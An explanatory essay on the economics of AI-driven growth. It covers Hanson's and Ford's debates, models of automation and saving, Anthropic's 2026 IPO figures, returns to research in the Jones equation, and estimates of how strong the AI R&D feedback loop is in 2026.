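Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 per cent a year. The share of labour is 0.25, that of computers 0.02 and that of other capital 0.5. The labour share is much lower than two-thirds because Hanson counts education and training as capital. Before the machines arrive, growth is

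(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3 per cent,

and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, computers take over labour's share as well, which gives them 0.27 in all. Growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23 = 45 per cent,

and output doubles every 18 months. The falling price of computers now affects more than a quarter of production, where before it affected a fiftieth.

By the rule from the 1998 model, savers in such an economy would want a return of about 46.5 per cent, so the worst project would have to pay that much too. Machines that replace labour can thus meet the condition Hanson had called the most difficult, at least in a model where firms can produce any kind of capital instantly, nothing wears out, and computer prices fall at the same pace forever. Later writers on bottlenecks question whether all the other inputs would keep up.

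Hanson checked how much the result depended on machines doing everything. If people still want some services from human beings, so that human labour keeps a share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In another version, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 then reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive to small changes in the human share is not much use for forecasting, and Hanson based his main results on the version with a fixed rate of improvement.

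Wages rise with output while computers do only a few jobs and mostly complement human work. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, which in this example halve every two years. Human incomes could still rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital. In a version with many kinds of jobs, machines could go from doing a quarter of them to three-quarters in four years. Ford thought an economy could not survive such a change.

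### Ford's technology paradox

Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, accused both economists and technologists of neglect. He wrote that most economists found it "almost unthinkable" that technology could put a large part of the workforce permanently out of work, and that technologists were caught up in the technology and perhaps assumed the economic problems would somehow work themselves out. Near the end of the book he described a "technology paradox".

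1. Machines take over a large share of routine jobs, perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of those held by average people. They need only narrow skills for this, so it happens long before anyone builds a truly intelligent machine.
2. The people who lose these jobs cannot find new ones. Their spending falls, and those who still have jobs spend less because they are afraid.
3. More advanced technology requires trillions of dollars of investment, which nobody will provide without expecting a vibrant market for the result.
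4. Progress therefore slows sharply or stops, and technology may "essentially kill itself off".

Ford expected this only if governments left the economic system unchanged, and he proposed that they tax businesses to give most people an income.

The paradox fails if investors pay for advanced AI before machines take most routine jobs, because the loss of customers then comes too late to prevent its development. Ford pictured narrow automation and intelligent machines as separate stages, with separate investments. A general-purpose AI system belongs to both, because the same system can answer a company's customers and write code for AI researchers. Ford was more accurate about which workers would be affected. He thought that office workers might be the first targets, since machines for manual work are expensive to build, and that automation might hit graduates in entry-level jobs especially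 hard.

In *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputed the idea that lost wages would mean lost demand. He welcomed Ford's willingness to consider machines that could do most jobs, but called his economics misguided. If labour receives a smaller share of the income from production, the owners of capital must receive a larger one. Ford had argued that nobody could sell 40 mobile phones to one person, however rich. Hanson answered that producers could make what rich people wanted instead, and that innovation was just as feasible for elite products.

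Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 65 going to workers and 35 to owners. Workers spend everything on consumption, while owners consume 40 per cent of their income and invest the rest. Consumption is then 79 and investment 21. Now machines raise output to 150 but reduce total wages to 20. Owners receive 130, consume 52 and invest 78. Total consumption has fallen to 72, as Ford feared, but people still buy all 150 units because investment has more than tripled. Demand would collapse only if the owners held on to their money instead of consuming or investing it.

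In *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, Ford (2009) replied that the main problem was how much the economy would produce, not how people divided it. He imagined unemployment passing 15 per cent and then 20 per cent. Homeowners who expected to lose their jobs would stop paying their mortgages, and firms with falling sales would automate more jobs or fail. Consumption and investment would then fall together. Hanson conceded that sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption implied falling production. Ford pointed to the recession of the time, in which production had clearly fallen.

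Ford was right about the short run. In the example, the new investment of 78 has to come from owners whose tenants and borrowers may be defaulting. If they hold cash instead, firms cannot sell all their output and will cut production. But the recession began with a financial crisis, and it is not evidence that a more productive economy would remain short of customers for decades. The paradox depends on a permanent shortage of customers, because a temporary slump would only delay the building of the next machine.

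Another possible answer is that firms can sell to other firms. In a discussion on the rationality forum LessWrong, Ford objected that consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending in GDP, and that the steel General Motors buys adds nothing to GDP until someone buys the car. That is correct for steel, which goes into the product, but a robot that General Motors keeps for ten years is an investment, which GDP includes. Ford addresses this in his book, where he argues that firms invest only because they expect consumers to spend later, so all spending ultimately depends on "individual people buying stuff".

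Ford has a point about the very long run, since there is little reason to build machines that never produce anything a person wants. But the people who want the output need not be the workers who lost their jobs, and they may be willing to wait. A wealthy investor can fund data centres for many years in the hope of medical treatments, political influence or a bigger fortune. Ford's own list of signs to watch for also counts against the paradox. He predicted that weak consumer spending would push investment towards labour-saving technologies such as robotics and AI, because firms with falling sales want to cut costs. As long as that continues, unemployment that weakens consumer spending also encourages investment in AI.

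Government support could also replace the missing customers' spending. *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots* describes a later version of the proposal, in which taxes on the rich would fund a guaranteed income for Americans only. If such a policy is practical, the paradox depends on governments failing to adopt it. They might, but voters who had lost their wages would have a strong reason to demand it.

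### Models in which automation reduces later output

Some economists have built models with an outcome like the one Ford feared. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues argue that people who lose good jobs to machines might be unable to buy what the machines produce. Under certain conditions in their model, "supply reduces demand" and everyone is worse off in the long run.

*Robots Are Us* models an economy with overlapping generations, in which each person lives for two periods and works only when young. High-tech workers are better at analytical tasks and write software, while low-tech workers are better at tasks that involve empathy and dealing with people. New code adds to the existing stock, and the workers who wrote it earn money by licensing it. If old code stays useful for longer, the stock builds up and firms need less new code. High-tech workers' pay eventually falls,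 so they save less for old age. The next generation then has less capital to work with and produces less.

Sachs and Kotlikoff, in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, reach a similar result with unskilled young workers. Machines reduce their wages, so they can afford less training and invest less. The next generation starts with fewer skills and less capital, which lowers its wages further. The decline eventually stops, but until then each generation may be worse off than its parents.

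In these models the damage comes from too little saving, whereas Ford worried about too little spending. The models assume that saving comes from the wages of the young. If long-lived investors or companies own most of the capital and reinvest their profits, automation gives them more to save, and the main reason for the decline disappears. Rich countries have many such owners, so the assumption is a serious limitation.

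In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little and when consumers readily switch to the goods that robots make. In some versions of their model, small improvements make people poorer in the long run but large ones make them richer. An intelligence explosion would presumably be a large improvement, so the model supports Ford less than its harmful cases alone would suggest.

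All three groups of economists conclude that redistribution can prevent the harm. In the models of Sachs and his colleagues, the transfers go between generations and work by allowing the young to save and train. Ford, by contrast, wanted to give people money so that they would spend it.

### Investment in AI in 2026

The prospectus that Anthropic published in late October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, shows that investors are willing to fund AI. They should be reluctant if they thought automation was about to destroy their market. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which reports on a prospectus from shortly before, gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, twelve times the previous year's, and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half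 of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone.

Third-quarter revenue was 45 per cent higher than second-quarter revenue. Together with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled before growth slowed. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Zvi attributes about $72 billion of that to a change in the accounting value of its liabilities. The company had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and it has to record a larger loss when the shares are worth more. Zvi estimates that cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

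Anthropic's planned spending on compute is much larger than its revenue, which suggests that it expects a much bigger market. Zvi estimates its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to Hindustan Times, these commitments include at least $110 billion for Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by some point in 2029. Once all the capacity is available, the SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

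These figures undermine Ford's order of events, because enormous investment has begun before machines have taken most routine jobs. They can't show what investors would do after mass unemployment, which hasn't happened. The closest thing to an early sign is weaker employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and economists dispute how much of this decline AI has caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect on demand would be small. If these workers earned 2 per cent of all wages and one in five lost their jobs, total wages would fall by 0.4 per cent, compared with the loss of 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary jobs in Ford's argument. The effect Sachs and Kotlikoff describe would be more worrying, because people who can't get a first job also fail to acquire skills the economy may need later.

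AI companies also depend less directly on ordinary consumers than mobile phone makers do. Business Today reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients had no long-term contract. If those clients' own sales fell, they might cancel, as Ford would predict, or they might buy more AI so they could employ fewer people. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales are still only about $67 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of US GDP, so they could grow a great deal even in a stagnant economy by taking business from other suppliers.

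The prospectus presents AI-accelerated progress as both a plan and a danger. On Zvi's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warnings that models that help make their successors could pass on flaws "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News adds that AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement.

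Companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, so the warnings are little guide to how likely managers think these events are. The plan is better evidence of the incentive because it describes what the company is asking people to fund, although a company raising money also has reason to make its prospects sound exciting. The prospectus makes more modest claims about revenue. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company as saying it does not expect growth to continue "at comparable rates".

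Anthropic also tells investors that AI may disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did. It lists special taxes on AI among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times. Ford wanted taxes to preserve the market for technology, but they are a cost to an investor in one AI company.

A company that expects to lose unless it closes the loop, by using AI to improve AI, is in the kind of race Hanson described. It will spend as soon as it can raise the money, even if the same research would be cheaper in five years, and its shareholders may earn only an ordinary return. AI companies' revenue shows that one kind of project has attracted customers very quickly. Hanson's model produces an economic singularity only if returns also become very large on the least promising projects that anyone still funds, such as a warehouse or a dental practice.

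## Returns to research: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Investors who pay an AI company to "close the loop" are funding research that the company's own systems would increasingly do. This funding sets off an intelligence explosion only if each advance brings the next one sooner. Good did not state this premise, but later singularity writers stated it in several forms, which are easier to compare using an equation from growth economics.

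### Three versions of Good's missing premise

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much an AI could increase its capacity to think by spending thought on getting more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms. He called this unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He considered the problem closer to economics than to physics because an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for the investment with the highest return and try to get round obstacles. He sketched three cases.

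In the "intelligence fizzle", equal steps in performance need exponentially more computing, so gains grow only logarithmically. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains 6.908 units, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If it adds this gain to its effort, the next round yields 6.915, and later rounds yield about the same. Machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might still exist, but millions of them would achieve little more than one, and people would be cheaper to employ. Intel would have "insufficient economic incentive" to build new chip factories.

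The "intelligence combustion" scenario is modeled on the world economy, where output has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested in science and technology. AI becomes one more contributor, so growth speeds up gradually. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, an AI reinvests its gains in its own intelligence. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or computing to make their brains larger or faster, but an AI could rewrite its own software or buy more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory.

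In 2010 Chalmers stated the premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the more than two dozen writers who commented on his paper concentrated on the thesis.

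Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

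### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that economists now often apply to AI. Leaving out a constant for the productivity of each researcher, its central equation is:

yearly progress = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The growth rate of technology is L^λ ÷ A^β, where L is research effort and A is the level of technology. Ord (2026) explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or needing time to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises progress by only about 52 per cent. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size grows technology only half as fast once technology has improved fourfold.

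With human researchers, growth therefore slows down unless somebody keeps adding researchers. AI changes this because better technology can itself supply the effort. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI systems that can do a researcher's job, and C for the amount of compute they run on. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

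growth rate = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes twelve months.

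| λ | β | Return (λ/β) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Finite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 10 years | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8.6 years | 29.4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 5 | 28% shorter | 3.4 years | 3.5 years |

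In the third row, A becomes infinite after about 15 years, while in the first it never does. Yet the first three doublings take 34 months in the third row and 39 in the first, so a company that measured its progress for three years could easily fail to tell which case it was in. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee fast change. Two processes with the same return can also reach infinity at very different dates, because the ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

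The equation shows what each writer was assuming. Chalmers's thesis does not mention time. If every generation of machines takes equally long to build and improves by the same percentage, growth is exponential and the return is exactly 1, so his thesis alone only reaches the threshold. But Chalmers expected that a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation, which would make growth faster than exponential.

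In Bostrom's fraction, optimisation power corresponds to L^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β−1). If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, λ and β are both 1 and growth is again exponential. Bostrom got infinite intelligence at 18 months by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which means that β is zero and percentage gains don't get harder as they accumulate.

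Yudkowsky's fizzle, combustion and explosion scenarios correspond roughly to returns below, near and above 1. But in his fizzle progress almost stops, while in the Jones equation progress below the threshold keeps slowing without ever stopping. Ord considers this lack of a ceiling a by-product of the equation's simple form, and notes that slightly more flexible equations easily produce one.

### Yudkowsky's Lucas critique

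In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasts that relied on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Economists had measured the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists need to model the preferences, technology and constraints that produced the old pattern.

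Yudkowsky applied this to his argument against extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. When he raised the objection with Kurzweil in person, Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as their designers' ability. In Jones's terms, that would require λ and β to be exactly equal.

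Yudkowsky's own rough calculation went to the other extreme. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers who run on those computers will need 18 months for the first doubling, then 9, then 4.5, and computing speed will become infinite after 36 months. This assumes a λ of 1 and a β of zero, as Bostrom later did. Yudkowsky offered the 36 months only as a hint that research should go much faster once researchers can speed themselves up, not as a forecast. Ord finds nearly the same calculation in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, with a first doubling of two years and infinity after four. By 2003 Kurzweil preferred an equation in which progress is proportional to A × log A. This would explain the "double exponential" growth he had written about, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

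Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that any regular increase in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would imply that human engineers should have made less than exponential progress in computing, which is false. This argument works only if the number of engineers stays the same. If research effort grows by 10 per cent a year and the return is 0.5, technology grows by a steady 5 per cent a year. That growth is exponential, but progress would still slow down if AI took over the research on a fixed supply of chips. A smooth trend is therefore not evidence of a high return unless it is compared with the growth of research effort.

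Yudkowsky had made such a comparison elsewhere in the paper. He noted that Intel's research hours and spending had risen exponentially, but that the power of its chips had doubled faster than the cost of developing them. Hanson, who debated him on the subject, distrusted quantities such as "difficulty" that nobody can measure directly. This objection applies less to a return to research, because it is the ratio of two growth rates that people can at least estimate.

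Lucas's point also applies to λ and β, since the evidence on them comes mostly from human research. The difficulty of finding new ideas probably depends mainly on the problem, but duplication depends more on who does the research. A million copies of one AI system might share every result at once, which would raise λ, or they might all try the same idea, which would lower it.

### Ideas getting harder to find

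The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. Thorstad reports that they found an eighteen-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and capital into it. Other studies he cites found similar declines in research productivity. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60 per cent from 1971 to 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent.

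Bostrom supported his assumption about recalcitrance by supposing that computing capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad uses the semiconductor figure to argue that Bostrom misread the history, and Thorstad is right, because effort was far from constant.

But the same figure implies a high return to research. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives a return of roughly 5, far above the threshold. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 rather than Bostrom's zero, and the correction makes little difference. With a first doubling of two years, the finite date would come after 4.7 years instead of 4.

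Thorstad infers from the figure that recalcitrance was increasing, which is correct for percentage gains. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell, because a doubling in 2014 took eighteen times the effort of a doubling in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors.

A return of 5 is still a poor forecast for self-improving AI. It would apply only if AI could supply everything that went into the progress, including capital equipment that can't be copied like software. It is also an average over four decades, and many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. The figure doesn't carry over to other fields either. Yudkowsky found that growth curves differed across his examples, which included computer chess, chip-making, human evolution and scientific publishing, and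 concluded that no single law of returns covers them all. Progress in AI itself is the more relevant case.

### Returns in software and AI algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of the history of software and AI algorithms, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025). In both studies, earlier progress does not make later progress easy enough to cause acceleration by itself. Acceleration would require another feedback loop, such as AI systems doing the research.

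Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return, taking that loop into account, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it triples when that compute falls to a third. One 2024 study estimated that it triples each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has also tripled each year. If both triple, the return is 1, exactly on the threshold.

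This result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while others cover the whole process of making a model. If effort triples every year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply the following returns.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings per year | Implied return |
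|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The figure for effort is nearly as uncertain. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people and compute. If effort had only doubled each year, the middle estimate would imply a return of 1.6. The method also assumes steady progress. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so an error in the compute figures becomes an error in the return.

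Estimated returns range from 0.4 to 2.1, which is consistent with either an acceleration or a fade. These estimates therefore cannot establish that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, or that AI research has passed the threshold for one. The return is also only part of the test that Cunningham and colleagues apply, and on their rough calibration the whole loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

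### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against a demanding version of the singularity hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that they would grow in this way. Of his reasons, the closest to the Jones equation is that good ideas become harder to find.

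He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems that remain. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. The Jones equation already includes this effect, as β, and growth still accelerates if discoveries lead to new researchers fast enough. The number of AI researchers also compounds over many rounds. Critics put a similar point to Thorstad, that standard growth models assume strongly diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI. He answered that he had never called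 diminishing returns decisive, that they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that he was asking for a strong argument to overcome them. That is fair, and the evidence about algorithms doesn't yet support such an argument. But his answer makes diminishing returns a reason for uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, which is weaker than a reason to expect that it won't happen.

Another of his five reasons is that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

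Ord points out that such comparisons depend on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither description is obviously the right one. Models that define A as efficiency avoid this problem because they measure it by the number of AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Ord objects that these models describe an explosion of labour instead of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

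However, this reply applies only once AI can do a researcher's whole job. Before that point, research effort may rise much more slowly than efficiency. If doubling A raised effective research effort by only a quarter of a doubling, a return of 2 would shrink to 0.5.

Thorstad's other reasons are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, that physical limits will slow progress, and that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process. He notes that if one-tenth of an algorithm cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest gets. The point about extraordinary claims is weaker than it looks against a return near 1, because such a return assumes only that AI can replace the researchers.

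His objections are most convincing when he insists that the growth must last. He criticises Chalmers's example of Turing because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. One case from that period cannot show that proportional gains will continue through many generations. He also doubts that Turing's lead in design ability was small, or that it amounted to a lead in intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

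World population shows why extrapolation is risky. In 1960, a well-known model based on its hyperbolic growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected a peak of around 11 billion.

How long growth has to last depends on what the singularity hypothesis claims. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, answers sceptics like Thorstad by defending a weaker claim than the one he attacks, namely that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. If the return stayed above 1 for ten doublings of efficiency and then collapsed, the hypothesis in Thorstad's sense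 would be refuted. But an AI company could by then run a thousand times as many artificial researchers on the same chips, which would be one of the largest changes in the history of research.

### The time each round takes

The finite dates in the Jones calculation also depend on progress being continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, since somebody has to design, train and test each new model before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. If generation times have a lower limit above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so growth can't reach infinity by then, however large the improvement per round.

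He thinks there is very likely a lower limit on how short the rounds can get. A new technology for making chips can take decades, and a better pretraining method takes months. Changes to the software around a model can take seconds, but they probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He expects growth to accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when they can get no shorter, and finally level off. Rising growth rates would therefore not show that capability was going to become infinite by some finite date. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite at every date.

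A lower limit on how long a round takes matters sooner when returns are high. Suppose each round takes at least a month and brings one doubling. With a return of 5, as in the last row of the earlier table, the limit would take effect after eight doublings, a little over three years from the start. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it would take effect after 36 doublings, nearly fourteen years from the start. Growth would then be only exponential, but at one doubling a month, efficiency would still multiply about 4,000-fold every year until something else slowed it.

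## The feedback loop inside AI companies, and how strong it is in 2026

The threshold in the Jones equation applies once AI can do a researcher's whole job. AI companies have not reached that point. Their systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but people still set the goals and make many of the decisions. Whether progress now feeds on itself depends on how much extra research each gain in AI capability brings.

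Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on this question to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on when automation could make growth accelerate, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model, an early attempt to work out how quickly AI might take off. Their September 2026 paper derives a condition that AI companies could check against their own records.

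### Three links

The loop inside an AI company has three links.

1. Better algorithms raise capability, because the company gets a stronger model from the same training compute.
2. Higher capability raises research effort, because AI does more of the work or helps people do it faster.
3. More research effort improves the algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

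return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the Jones equation, so the condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Because the terms multiply, one very small term can offset two large ones. For example, if a more capable model hardly helps the researchers, it makes little difference how quickly algorithms turn into capability.

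A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up research, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction below the critical point. At a strength of 0.5, AI would double the effect of a company's research spending without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

### The calibration

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

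Across many models, a doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since both let a company train as if it had twice the chips. For the return to research it uses 1, the middle estimate. With a return of 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. So 4.5 points of extra capability must double research effort, which works out at roughly 15 per cent per point. (The authors divide 1 by 6.5, the elasticity of capability to compute. With compounding, the figure is nearer 17 per cent.)

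The estimate of how much each point raises productivity is much cruder. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding assistant, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it made them less productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If those 16 points produced the whole gain, each point raised productivity by 9 per cent.

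On these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, Claude would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff estimated their own gains. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes only people's work, which is just one of the inputs to research. It comes from the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain is spread over more points and the loop is weaker.

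All these corrections weaken the loop. The return to research could raise or lower the result, because estimates of it range from 0.4 to 2.1.

| Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed | Loop strength if AI made research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI made research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
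| 1.1 | 14% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop's strength is already above 1 if the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own estimate of their productivity are both right. The second probably isn't, so the paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak is more likely. But that conclusion is about the average over the whole period. Suppose AI had made research 1.5 times as productive by the eleventh of the 16 points and four times as productive by the last. Each of the final five points would then have added over 20 per cent, well past the threshold, although the average would still be 9 per cent.

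Spending offers another way to estimate how research effort responds to capability. If companies spend efficiently, each input's share of spending shows how much research depends on it. The response to capability is then the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Older estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI at the higher estimate, or all of it at the lower. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

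That growth is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. Another is that each gain in capability seems to help researchers more than it used to. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research. A model that fails halfway through a task may save no time, while a slightly better one that finishes it saves a day.

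### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects much of it. Its 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", or completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

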